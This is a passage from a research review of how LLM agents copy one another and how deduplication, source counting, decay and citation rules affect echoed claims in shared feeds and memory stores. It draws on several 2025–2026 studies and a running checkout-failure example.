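Moltbook's agents have no shared task, so they lose nothing by ignoring one another. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied agents that did have a reason to read what others wrote. In May and June 2026, agents taking a timed test left notes for one another on small public wikis. Each agent ran for a few hours at most and kept no memory afterwards, so the wiki pages were its only link to earlier agents. The main analysis covers 1,201 usernames and 5,929 edits.

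The wiki's record includes the text that was visible to each agent before it wrote, which Moltbook's record lacks. An agent could see the page it was editing and a list of recent edits. The researchers compared agents' choices with the options on display and found that agents copied those options nearly in proportion to how often they appeared. A page that took up a fifth of the recent list had about a one-in-five chance of being the next page an agent joined. Usernames followed the same rule. The agents built 1,201 names from only 256 different pieces, most often "Open", "AI" and "Agent".

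Wording followed it too. The researchers tracked 17 choices between two forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of the test. If *s* is the share of form A on the page, the probability that an agent writes A is

*P*(A) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*

Here *a* is the chance that an agent writes A when only the other form is visible, and *b* is the chance that it writes the other form when only A is visible. For instance, if *a* and *b* are both 0.05 and 80% of the page uses A, the next agent writes A with probability 0.77.

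These two constants distinguish copying from habit. Their sum averaged 0.09 for names coined on the wiki, so agents rarely used a coined name unless it was on the page. For typographic habits, such as writing "CONFIRMED" in capitals, the sum was 0.28, because the model often writes that way unprompted. Two messages that share a coined name are therefore more likely to be connected than two that share a habit, which could help a coordinator trace echoes after the attributions are gone.

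When the page and the list of recent edits favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, each page was fairly consistent, but conventions differed between pages. A simulation with copying and a little individual habit reproduced most of this pattern, even though no simulated agent preferred a form for its quality.

This strong influence need not contradict Li and colleagues' finding on Moltbook, because the wiki study looks at the next thing an agent writes with a page in view, whereas Li and colleagues look at an agent's next 20 posts. If feed content disappears from an agent's context after each session, as Dube and colleagues found, copying could be strong for a few minutes and undetectable a day later.

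The wiki agents were also unusually alike, since they came from one company's testing system and worked on the same kind of task. A mixed population might copy less. The study measured names, wording and choice of page, but did not follow a claim through successive notes to see whether an answer changed or an error spread. It therefore shows that deployed agents copied each other, but not whether content was lost along a chain.

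### Chirper.ai and the AI Village

Chirper.ai is an older agent-only network with more than 7 million posts. In their comparison of platforms, Li and colleagues report about 65,000 agents there, which run on preset models. This setup should limit the use of private scripts like those that flood Moltbook. If Chirper.ai's agents write similar posts, shared training is a more likely explanation than it would be on Moltbook, because owners supply less of the variety.

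The AI Village, at the other extreme, has a small group of agents that share goals and talk in a common chat. Repetition there can mean duplicated work, as when two agents research the same question or build the same spreadsheet. Counting copied messages would not reveal this, because the agents could describe the same job in different words. An observer would have to compare what each agent did and determine whether the second attempt was an accident or a deliberate check on the first.

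## Can duplicates be removed before other agents read them?

Software that removes duplicates has to distinguish accidental repeats from deliberate checks, usually from the text alone. It can remove them when it delivers a message to another agent or when an agent writes to a shared store. A mistake at the store can hide a fact from every later reader, whereas one at delivery affects one reader in one round.

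### Withholding repeated answers in a debate

*S2-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) filters the responses in a debate by comparing their final answers. The agents first answer a question alone. In later rounds they work in small groups, and the software extracts the final answer from each response. Before an agent reads the other responses, the software discards any whose answer matches the agent's own or one it has already received. If nothing is left, the agent skips the round. The groups also exchange summaries. The debate ends when they all agree, or with a majority vote if they don't.

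The table shows results for five GPT-4 agents and up to four rounds, with tokens per question.

| Questions | Full debate | Tokens | S2-MAD | Tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.3% | 50,400 | 94.2% | 2,780 | 94.5% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 78.7% | 70,900 | 77.3% | 11,200 | 84.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 61,700 | 88.1% | 4,710 | 92.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.7% | 109,600 | 60.8% | 27,100 | 75.3% |

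According to the paper, accuracy falls by less than 2%, but on MMLU it fell by 2.7 points. Most of the token saving seems to come from not holding a debate. One GPT-4 answer to a GSM8K question takes about 380 tokens, so five answers use about 1,900 of the 2,780 tokens, which leaves little for discussion.

The filter itself may reduce accuracy. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, switching it off while keeping the rest of the method raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.6% but nearly tripled token use. The repeated answers may have helped because an agent that sees two others agree has more reason to check its own work.

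Zeng and colleagues also tried using embeddings to compare whole responses. On MATH with GPT-4o-mini, a similarity cut-off of 0.96 gave 69.0% accuracy and one of 0.40 gave 74.5%, compared with 72.3% for full debate. The agents had to follow a strict format, which made all their responses similar, so the lower cut-off probably discarded nearly everything. The best result may therefore have come from agents that hardly read each other's responses, much like the votes without debate described earlier.

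Two other groups have tested S2-MAD on harder questions. *SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) used only questions on which six agents initially disagreed. S2-MAD beat a vote on the initial answers by 2.6 to 7.1 points, but it used three to eight times as many tokens, which could have been used to collect more votes. The other test, by a group that developed a rival method, was less favourable to S2-MAD.

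### Choosing which messages to pass on

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents conditional progressive pruning. Three different models debate for three rounds, and a small trained network selects which messages each agent receives. For each message, the network takes as input the question, the message and a numerical profile of the receiving agent, built from that agent's answers to sample questions. It evaluates the agent's own previous response first, then the others in a fixed order. Each message it keeps is added to the question before it evaluates the next one. The value of a message can therefore depend on the messages already kept for that agent, although the method has no explicit check for duplicates.

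Training rewards the network when a message turns a wrong answer into a right one and penalises it for the reverse. The table gives accuracy on 100 test questions from each set, with costs relative to full debate.

| Method | MATH-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 65.7% | 67.5% | 63.7% | 100% |
| Messages removed at random | 64.5% | 65.3% | 64.2% | 90–92% |
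| S2-MAD | 60.0% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 92–97% |
| Conditional progressive pruning | 68.2% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 98–99% |
| Separate answers from all three models, then a vote | 64.0% | 62.7% | 66.2% | 57–108% |

S2-MAD saved only 3% to 8% here, probably because three different models facing hard questions agree less often. On all three sets, it also did worse than removing messages at random. This is further evidence that agreement between agents can be useful to a reader.

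Conditional progressive pruning had the highest accuracy but barely reduced cost. In its main setting, keeping an unnecessary message earned the same reward as withholding it, so training did little to discourage unnecessary messages. In a test with a newer model in the team, Ye and colleagues penalised unnecessary messages instead, and the average number of messages passed on fell from 15.8 to 7.2 out of 18. Cost fell from 94% to 77% of that of full debate, but accuracy also fell, from 65.2% to 60.0%.

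On MMLU-Pro, the method scored only 0.2 points higher than a vote that cost a fifth less. This result doesn't support the paper's claim to have settled whether debate is worthwhile.

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the filter. The model reads all the responses and the current majority answer, then returns the ID numbers of the responses that disagree most with the majority and with one another. The software forwards those responses unchanged, or all the responses if the model selects none. Each agent also sees the majority answer and an uncertainty score for each response.

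With four agents, this method, called diversity-aware retention, beat ordinary debate by 2 to 10 points and a plain vote by 1 to 6, depending on which of four small models the agents used. These figures are averages over six sets of questions. The researchers reported the better of two rounds for the debate methods, which gives those methods a slight advantage over a vote.

Selecting for disagreement accounts for only part of the gain. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3% and the full method 79.7%, but a version that kept similar answers reached 73.0%. Leaving the text unchanged mattered more for the smallest model. Its arithmetic accuracy fell from 74.7% to 57.0% when the filter had to write out the messages it kept. A rule that only dropped repeated answers scored 69.0%.

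The method removed 6% to 32% of messages with four agents and 23% to 32% with eight. These figures don't measure tokens saved, because the filter has to process every message first. Responses took 3% to 14% longer.

### Sending each agent only what it lacks

All these experiments gave every agent the same information. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, divided the evidence among agents, so that the shared part was insufficient or pointed to a wrong answer. Their router passes on evidence but not opinions. It looks for rare words to work out which of the sender's evidence sentences a message restates. If *F*ᵢ is the set of sentences that agent *i* already holds, and *C*ⱼ the set that agent *j* has restated so far, agent *i* receives

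inboxᵢ = (union of *C*ⱼ over all senders *j*) − *F*ᵢ

The router delivers each sentence an agent is missing once per round, in its original wording, however many agents have repeated it. In groups of 64, about 3,600 tokens of evidence were sent to each agent per round, and the router delivered 85.

On HiddenBench, a set of puzzles in which the evidence is divided among agents, groups of 16 agents scored 76% to 89% with the router and 6% to 16% with ordinary messages, across seven open models. Over three benchmarks, the router raised accuracy by 39 to 77 points and reduced token use by 10% to 46%.

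Removing repeats accounted for only part of the improvement. When the router delivered every copy of the evidence sentences, accuracy on HiddenBench was 42% to 53%, still far higher than with ordinary messages. Adding back the senders' reasoning and answers cut accuracy from 88% to 44% for one model and to 54% for another. Accuracy was only 2% to 9% with a summary of the messages limited to the same length as the router's output.

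The puzzles suit this router because the evidence repeated in them favours a wrong answer. In a more natural test, where 32 agents searched for their own evidence, the router still gained 19 to 32 points. But it needs information in advance about what evidence each agent holds, and it does not check whether that evidence is true. It would also leave out a useful deduction that is not in any agent's evidence, such as agent K's objection to the database explanation.

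### Checking a claim before storing it

When a new claim arrives, a shared store's software normally retrieves the most similar existing entries, compares their claims with the new one, and then creates an entry, updates an old one or discards the new claim. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) also allows a store to merge two entries or quarantine a doubtful one.

In *AIM*, Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare new facts with stored ones. Their system extracts facts from a message and labels each one public or private. It then shows the model all existing public entries if the fact is public, or the user's own private entries if it is private. The model creates an entry if none matches, updates an outdated entry on the same topic, or does nothing if the fact is already stored. For example, if the stored failure rate for orders is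 1%, a report of 4% leads to an update, and a second report of 4% changes nothing.

Reading every entry avoids missing a match, but it takes more computation as the store grows. In a test with 672 simulated messages, the system with its best model chose exactly the expected operations 58.8% of the time, or 70.5% after allowing for the effects of its earlier mistakes. These figures also cover reading and deleting, so they do not measure the three-way decision alone.

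A check based on embeddings needs less computation. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) looks for an entry with the same type and title, then for one with a cosine similarity above 0.92. A match raises the old entry's access count, so an echo makes that entry look more useful.

The order of the checks matters too. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that in a working memory service, deduplication ran immediately and could pre-empt a slower search for contradictions. Since contradictory sentences can have very similar embeddings, a post reporting that errors had fallen from 4% to 1% might be removed as a duplicate before it was compared with the claim it contradicted.

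The Microsoft system in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) instead cleans the store in batches at regular intervals, removing duplicates and near-duplicates. It also gradually discards events that score low on importance. In a test on 120,000 events from a code editor's issue tracker, an event counted as important if later activity referred to it. The system made the store 58% smaller and achieved 97.2% retention precision, compared with 75.4% for keeping everything.

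A store can have high precision and still be missing many important events. If precision means the share of stored events that were important, as it usually does, then about 75 of every 100 original events were important. The smaller store held 42 events, 41 of them important, so it was missing about 34 important ones. Some of those may have been duplicates of events the system kept, but the precision figure doesn't show how many.

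In a test on 500 questions about long chat histories, accuracy was 78.4% with the full history and 76.8% after removing duplicates, a difference that could be due to chance. Merging similar messages into summaries reduced accuracy to 48.4%, because the summaries lost details needed to answer the questions. Software that finds two matching messages should therefore keep one of the originals instead of writing a new version.

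### The checkout report at two cut-offs

The checkout posts show why no similarity cut-off is safe. The next table gives invented embedding similarities to the monitoring agent's post, including the 0.90 used earlier for B's rewording. A strict filter removes only posts above 0.95, and a loose one removes all posts above 0.80.

| Message | Similarity | Strict filter | Loose filter | Own evidence |
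|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exact copy | 1.00 | removes | removes | no |
| C, summary | 0.94 | keeps | removes | no |
| D, guess | 0.93 | keeps | removes | no |
| H, test orders | 0.92 | keeps | removes | yes |
| B, rewording | 0.90 | keeps | removes | no |
| E, log reading | 0.84 | keeps | removes | yes |

The strict filter lets B's echo through, so a coordinator may still count it as confirmation. The loose filter removes the echo but also discards E's reading of the payment log, because half of E's post repeats the original report. The engineers then lose the only evidence that the card processor is timing out.

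A cut-off of 0.88 would remove B's post and keep E's, but it would also remove H's test orders. Comparing posts claim by claim would keep E's log reading but remove H's post, because it makes no new claim. AIM's rule would take no action on H's post, so the second measurement of the failure rate would be lost.

### Merging the text and counting the sources

The store can keep one copy of each claim together with a list of the separate observations behind it. After F and G have repeated D's guess, the record would look like this:

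| Claim | Messages | Separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| About 4% of checkouts are failing | 7 | 2 (error monitor, H's test orders) |
| Most failures are card-processor timeouts | 1 | 1 (payment log) |
| A database fault is to blame | 3 | 0 |

A coordinator that used the last column would investigate the card processor first.

Filling in that column requires a record of where each claim came from, because the text of a repeated claim doesn't show how well supported it is, as *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) notes. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) proposes that a paraphrase of a stored entry should inherit that entry's source, so that ten paraphrases still count as one source. The software running an agent could support this by recording which tools the agent used. B used no tool, so its post would inherit the error monitor as its source, while H's post would get a new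 source.

A single count can still mislead. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) argues that whether two entries are redundant depends on the question. For example, E's log shows 190 failures and 171 timeouts. An engineer looking for the cause needs both numbers, but they count as only one source for judging whether the log is reliable.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a shared store requires independent sources. Teams of six agents proposed claims over six rounds, and another agent then answered questions using only the store. Policies that merged near-duplicates and required two separate sources admitted 12% to 31% of false claims, depending on the model, but only 5% to 13% of true ones. These policies rejected true claims that had only one good source, but could admit a false claim that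 had been reworded.

In configurations that paired a false claim with a reworded copy, the answering agent repeated the claim 65% to 72% of the time under these policies. It never did so when the copy was exact. A version with perfect knowledge of who had copied whom blocked the reworded copies too, but it still admitted 95% of false claims that had a second, independent source, compared with 90% of true ones. Counting sources therefore prevents double counting but doesn't show whether the sources are right.

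Li and colleagues also tested Mem0, a memory system that merges duplicates as agents write. With one model, it merged 67% of the admitted claims, but the answering agent gave false answers 32% of the time with or without it. Most of the merged claims were false ones that the store already held.

All the policies in this benchmark either admitted a claim or held it back. None stored a claim with a count of its sources, so the benchmark did not test whether agents would use such a count well.

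### Drafting in isolation

Agents can also avoid echoes by writing before they read anyone else's work, as they do in the first round of most debates.

Isolating agents does not guarantee variety, as Chen and colleagues' mixed results for private first rounds, described earlier, suggest. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that a language model's product ideas were much less diverse when each came from a separate session than when one session produced many. A model can avoid repeating ideas it can see earlier in the same session, but separate sessions may all start with the idea the model is most likely to produce.

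In a similar test, Li and colleagues let agents write to the shared store but not read it. With Claude Opus 5, this reduced repetition and cut proposed claims from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, so about three quarters of the claims had depended on reading the store. The number of false entries barely changed, from 28 to 27 over 60 runs, because the errors came from the agents' original sources.

### From debate benchmarks to open networks

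The token savings from debate are unlikely to carry over directly to an open network. A debate question has a short final answer that software can extract and compare, but a post on a feed usually has no such answer. Even in debates, Zeng and colleagues' filter can miss matching views that are worded differently. Its savings also depend on agents reaching the same answer, as the test with three different models showed.

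Agents in a debate also usually share the same evidence, whereas a repeated answer on a feed might come from separate evidence, such as another agent's log or test. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites results for 15 models in which groups with divided evidence answered 30.1% of questions correctly, while a single agent with all the evidence answered 80.7%. Removing messages because their conclusions match would make it even harder for such groups to combine what they know.

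Siboni and colleagues' results are more relevant to open networks because their agents had different things to report. But unlike Moltbook, their setup had a question with a known answer and a router with a complete list of the agents' evidence.

Exact copies would be easy to remove on such a network, and removing them from the early Moltbook data would have cut about half of the comments. This would not necessarily bring in new ideas. In the conversations Kong and colleagues studied, a penalty for repeating recent content was one of the thirteen kinds of change that failed to restore diversity.

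## Would letting unreferenced items fade filter out echoes?

A penalty for repetition needs software that can recognise when one post repeats another. Decay doesn't need this comparison, because it lowers every item's weight over time unless something renews it. A post disappears if nobody refers to it, whatever its content. If agents seldom refer back to redundant posts, most echoes should disappear too.

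### Scent trails and shared feeds

The idea comes from ants. An ant that finds food marks its way home with a scent called a pheromone, and other ants tend to follow the strongest trail. Those that find food add more scent. The scent evaporates, so when the food runs out and ants stop renewing the trail, it fades and the ants go back to searching.

In 1959, after studying how termites build, the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" for coordination through marks left in a shared environment. Computer scientists later copied the way ants do this in ant colony optimisation, which searches for good solutions to problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Simulated ants try many tours and strengthen the trail along each one, strengthening it more when the tour is shorter. The program also weakens every trail by a fixed fraction in each round. Without this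 evaporation, the tours that the first ants happened to try could keep attracting all the others.

Digital records don't fade by themselves. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) makes this point about blockchains, where programs coordinate by reading and writing a shared public record. An outdated entry stays unless the software includes an expiry rule. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) proposes such a rule for coding agents. When an agent works around an error, the system would give the workaround a weight with a half-life. If the underlying fault went away, the weight would fall towards zero, and the next agent to come across the workaround could then delete it.

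### The decay rule in numbers

Let *w*(*t*) be an item's weight in cycle *t*, and *c*(*t*) the number of new references to it in that cycle. The decay factor λ is between 0 and 1, and the weight changes by

*w*(*t* + 1) = λ*w*(*t*) + *c*(*t*)

The system drops any item whose weight falls below a threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) uses the same kind of rule for digital pheromones, which moving agents leave on a virtual map.

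Suppose λ is 0.9, each item starts with a weight of 1, and the threshold is 0.2. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 cycles. An item that nobody references has a weight of 0.206 at cycle 15 and 0.185 at cycle 16, when the system drops it.

An item referenced every 10 cycles survives. Its weight falls to 0.35 before the first reference lifts it to 1.35, and eventually swings between about 0.54 and 1.54. An item that agents need only every 20 cycles disappears four cycles before they look for it.

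The next table shows the effect of faster and slower decay. The last column is for an item that was referenced once every cycle for a long time and then not at all.

| λ | Half-life (cycles) | Never referenced: dropped at cycle | Once popular: cycles from last reference to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 16 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 32 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 161 | 619 |

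At 0.80, the system also loses the item referenced every 10 cycles. At 0.95, it keeps the one needed every 20 cycles but holds twice as many unreferenced posts as at 0.90. At 0.99, a once-popular claim can stay for hundreds of cycles after agents stop using it.

Suppose a cycle in the checkout feed lasts five minutes and nobody refers to any of the posts. B's rewording and E's log reading each disappear 80 minutes after posting, because the rule doesn't depend on a post's content. If all posts fade at the same rate, the feed becomes shorter but the proportion of echoes stays the same.

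Decay also acts too late to prevent a false confirmation. The coordinator counts the messages at 14:45, 25 minutes after the first report, when that report still has a weight of 0.59 and its echoes weigh more. With λ at 0.7, the original report would have disappeared by then, but any echo posted a cycle or more later would remain. A remix is always younger than its source, so if neither is referenced, the source disappears first, and the remaining version may have lost its hedges and attribution.

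References could reverse that order if agents cited sources more often than remixes, but echoes can also keep each other alive by citation.

### Forgetting by age, use and importance

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* distinguishes three kinds of forgetting. Time-based forgetting depends only on an item's age. Frequency-based forgetting keeps what agents retrieve often. Importance-driven forgetting combines age and use with a judgement of the content. The decay rule above combines age and use, but it measures use by references rather than retrievals, so it misses cases where an agent reads a post and acts on it without mentioning it.

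Rules based on age and use take little compute because they need no extra calls to a language model. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that they can discard information that is important but rarely needed. It cites experiments on the memory system A-MEM in which a rule modelled on the human forgetting curve limited the size of the memory and made retrieval faster, but substantially reduced task performance.

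Combining several rules may work better. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six policies in 300 simulation runs with five memory limits. The policies included deleting the oldest item, the least recently used item or a random one, as well as decay by priority and summarising. A hybrid of these methods had the highest overall score, about 0.911, but that score combines coherence, completed goals and recall of social details with privacy and cost. Deleting memories can improve privacy and cost directly, so a high total doesn't show that the agents kept what they needed.

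Judging importance is difficult even with a detailed scoring system. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, tested such a system on 443,902 records from China Mobile's customer-service assistant. Their software scored each record for quality, business value, recency and use, and security risk, then deleted the lowest-scoring records to keep the store at 70% of its full size. Average query time fell from 11.1 to 8.6 seconds, and the software removed all the dangerous content the researchers had added.

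It also kept 99.99% of the records classed as generic but only 70.4% of those classed as important. Deleting 30% of the records at random would have kept about 70% of the important ones. A second sample, covering 31 provinces, gave nearly the same result (99.8% and 71.2%). The scoring did almost nothing to protect the records it was meant to favour, though the researchers describe the loss as a trade-off.

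### Unused does not mean useless

An agent can use a memory only if the software retrieves it. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) studied how often retrieval fails, using 30 questions about long chat histories. The histories averaged 487 stored messages, and the software gave the model up to six that seemed most similar to the question. Of the 113 messages needed for the answers, 61 (54%) never reached the model, even when the researchers repeatedly removed other messages at random. On a second benchmark, the share was 67%.

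One question was which streaming service a user had started using most recently. A message mentioning a free trial of Disney+ held part of the answer, but it ranked 23rd of 458 in similarity, so the software never retrieved it. When the researchers inserted it in six trials, the answer's score rose by an estimated 0.70 (standard error 0.33) on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that valued messages by their use would have treated this one as worthless.

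The same study also found some support for rules based on use. It compared several rules that each picked 30 messages to delete from every history. Picking the least-accessed messages selected needed ones at 0 to 0.11 times the rate expected by chance, because agents had accessed needed messages almost twice as often as typical ones. Picking the newest messages did worse, at 0.34 to 0.86 times the chance rate. A more sophisticated rule, which estimated each message's usefulness by removing messages from the store and comparing the answers, did no better than chance.

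This was a mild test, though. Thirty messages are only about 6% of a history, and a random selection would have included about seven needed messages across all 30 histories. A decay rule, by contrast, keeps running and eventually removes everything nobody uses.

Behnam and Wang's own method reserves some of the six places for messages drawn at random, which gives unretrieved messages a chance to prove useful. Needed messages then made up 5.2% of deletions, compared with 10.9% when the researchers varied only what was in the store. With two places reserved, the average answer score fell from 0.223 to 0.197, a difference that could be due to chance. A feed could also show each agent a few random older posts, so that a lack of references would be stronger evidence that a post isn't useful. But the researchers drew from a small pool that they had built to include the needed messages, and the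 practical methods they tried for choosing a pool found almost none of them.

### What wrong deletion costs

Deleting outdated facts can help a great deal if the system knows which facts are outdated. Vinayaka (2026) tested this in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* using invented histories in which facts change, such as a user moving from Boston to Austin. The software labelled each fact as current or outdated and usually deleted those labelled outdated before the model answered. With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points across three models, compared with keeping everything unlabelled. When half the labels were wrong, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

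Vinayaka then separated the two possible errors, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 150 questions. The table shows how accuracy changed with deletion, compared with keeping everything.

| Error rate | Errors keep outdated facts | Errors delete current facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 points | +4.7 points |
| 40% | +10.7 points | −3.3 points |

Losing a needed fact therefore did more damage than keeping an outdated one. Decay would cause such a loss whenever a true report went unmentioned for too long.

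Keeping every fact but marking some as outdated was also risky. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy by 15.7 points when the labels were perfect and lowered it by 11.8 points at the highest error rate. An item that stays in a feed with a misleadingly low weight could cause a similar problem if agents read the weight as a sign of quality.

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes software that archives every observation and selects which ones to use for each question. If a person changes jobs, the software leaves out the old employer when asked where the person works now, but can bring it back for a question about the past. Turning off this selective forgetting lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 points on three sets of questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. Preventing set-aside observations from returning lowered it by 3 to 9 points.

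Decay could work the same way in a feed, hiding a faded post from the default view but leaving it searchable. This would make mistakes reversible, but an agent would still have to know there was something to search for. Li and Li's system avoids that problem by having a language model go through the archive for each question, which gives up much of the saving that decay is supposed to bring.

Both studies concern facts that newer facts have replaced. An echo of the checkout report is different because it stays true as long as the report does.

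### Trails that trap a swarm

If trails fade too slowly, a group can get stuck on an old choice. Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, simulated roundworms that attract one another with scent, using a rule of the same form as the one above. The swarm chose among three sites, and after 100 steps the food moved from one site to another. The swarm settled at the new site in only 13 of 100 runs. In the others, the scent at the old site kept attracting worms, which added more scent even though the food was gone.

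The researchers then made a tenth of the worms insensitive to scent, so that they looked for food directly, and the swarm moved to the new site in every run. Fast-fading scent also kept the swarm flexible, whatever the share of these independent worms. When scent was long-lasting, making even 1% of the swarm independent could help. In an agent network, the counterpart would be a few agents that check logs and monitors without reading the feed.

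*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) tested decay with language models. Small Qwen models scheduled meetings by editing a shared timetable, without messaging one another. Each block of the timetable had a fitness score that rose when an agent improved the block and then faded, so that agents would eventually reconsider it. The agents solved 29 of 30 easy problems with decay and 26 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35). A version that lacked decay and two other features solved 27, which also suggests that the differences are mostly noise.

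The timetable agents also received hints based on rejected changes. A hint lost 5% of its weight in each step, and the software deleted it when its weight fell below 0.1. A hint that started with a weight of 1 would therefore last 45 steps. The trials ended after 50 steps, so few hints would have had time to expire.

Rodriguez describes how agents keep redoing good work if decay is too fast and never revisit a poor early solution if it is too slow. Decay here prompts a new check and deletes nothing from the timetable. A feed could likewise prompt an agent to recheck a claim when the claim's weight runs low. For the 4% failure rate, this would produce a new reading of the error monitor, which is more useful than keeping or deleting the old one.

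Different kinds of information may also need to fade at different rates. *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) describes a simulation in which simple agents without language models searched a grid for food, remembered what they found and left fading traces for others. Memories of danger kept 99.8% of their strength at each step, memories of food 98.5%, and memories of other agents 95%. The agents deleted memories whose strength fell below 0.2.

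Agents with memory but no traces scored 69% higher than agents with neither. Agents with traces but no memory did no better than agents with neither, and worse than agents that moved at random. In larger and more crowded grids, traces beat memory by 36% to 41% on a combined score, although the agents were less efficient at finding food.

These results provide little evidence about decay itself. A food memory with a starting strength of 1 would take 107 steps to reach the threshold, but the main runs lasted only 100. One version slowed the decay of food memories but also gave memory more influence over movement, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

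### The claude-bus fleet

The closest working system to an agent feed with decay is claude-bus, which Nicholls describes in *Fleet Divergence Parameter Ψ*. Up to 21 language-model agents with different roles coordinate through a shared database. They leave marks of several types there, such as trails, alarms and territory claims, and the marks fade over time.

Nicholls measures how far the agents complement one another:

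Ψ = synergy / (synergy + redundancy)

Synergy is information available only from the agents' outputs taken together, and redundancy is the overlap between those outputs. Ψ measures the balance between the two, and is 0 if all the agents produce the same thing. Over 92 hourly measurements, output quality was highest at a Ψ of about 0.59 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.68), which corresponds to about 41% redundancy. Quality was lower when the agents overlapped more than this, and when they overlapped much less.

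That result fits the idea that some repetition is useful, but the evidence is weak. Nicholls is the only author and heads the company behind the research. The study estimates synergy from coordination messages, so a productive hour with a lot of coordination could score well on both Ψ and quality without one causing the other. It estimates redundancy from shared words, giving rare words more weight, so it would miss most of the overlap between the checkout report and B's rewording.

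The study also has no comparison with decay switched off, so it can't show whether letting marks fade reduced redundancy or improved the output.

### How far the analogy goes

The case for using decay against echoes rests on analogy, because none of these studies tests decay on remixed messages. The memory experiments delete chat messages, outdated facts or customer records. Rodriguez's agents edit a timetable, and the other simulations involve worms or simple agents on a grid. The agents on claude-bus exchange text, but Nicholls doesn't trace which messages are remixes or how long they last.

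The analogy is weakest in how trails gain strength. In ant colony optimisation, the program measures the length of each tour and gives shorter tours stronger trails. But an agent can refer to D's guess about the database without checking whether it is right. A lack of references is also hard to interpret. If the agents' software fetches only the latest 20 posts, the 21st may get no references because no agent saw it.

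Decay is better suited to removing outdated news than to filtering echoes. Once engineers have fixed the checkout, agents should stop mentioning the 4% failure rate, and the report and its rephrased versions can all fade. While the fault lasts, an echo is as current as its source, so a coordinator has no reason to discount it because of its age.

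## What goes wrong when citations decide what survives?

Under the decay rule, an agent renews a post by referring to it, whether or not the post is right. Agents on the Mycel Network ended up with a similar rule by accident, and a false number kept circulating there even though a correction was available.

### A false count and its correction

*What Happens When Digital Pheromones Don't Evaporate*, by Mycel Network, describes 19 agents that coordinate without a manager. They publish permanent records of their work, called traces, which other agents read, build on and cite. The network's specification, *Every Agent on Our Network Does 7 Things. That's the Whole Spec*, gives each trace a field for the earlier traces it cites.

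Nothing in the shared store expires, but the agents' software compresses each agent's context window as it fills up. According to the operators, it keeps what agents have recently cited and drops the rest, so cited traces get more readers and then more citations. This is citation-based persistence, in which items stay visible only if others reference them, whether by rule or as a side effect of design.

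One agent published a made-up count of 145 lessons, when the true number was 86. The store also held a correction, but agents cited the wrong number more often. Ordinary compression can leave a visible gap, such as a broken reference. Here, an agent that read the wrong number had no sign that anything was missing, so it would have looked for the correction only if it already doubted the count.

This is weak evidence. It is the operators' own account of 70 days, and one of the article's two named authors is an agent on the network. The operators caught the one error by hand and don't know how many others exist. The article doesn't report how often agents cited each number or measure what the compression kept. Agents may have repeated 145 because they saw it first or found it plausible.

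The longer report, *Multi-Agent Coordination Without Hierarchy* (2026), covers 18 agents over the same length of time. Its main findings are about specialisation, trust scores and resistance to bad actors, and don't include the miscount. In a summary with the same title, Mycel Network says the trust scores were tested on only three cases and that the claim about bad actors comes from a simulation.

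Also according to the summary, agents that covered the same ground as an established agent received fewer citations and moved to other topics. That would reduce duplicated work but could also discourage replication. Agent H's test orders, for example, covered the same ground as the monitoring agent's report, but they independently confirmed the 4% failure rate.

The case article attributes the problem to a lack of decay, although another article from Mycel Network (2026) lists decay among the network's three basic rules. Adding decay might not have helped, because with λ at 0.9, a count that agents cite in every cycle settles at a weight of 10, while a correction that nobody cites disappears after 16 cycles.

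### What an early lead is worth

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether early popularity attracts more attention regardless of content. Agents read the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers, in random order, and chose which to read in full. They could see how many earlier agents in their community had chosen each paper.

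Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers a head start of five invented selections. Later agents selected these papers 60% of the time, and 14% of the time in communities where the same papers started from zero. In each community, half of the 20 papers had a head start, so the gap combines what the favoured papers gained with what their rivals may have lost.

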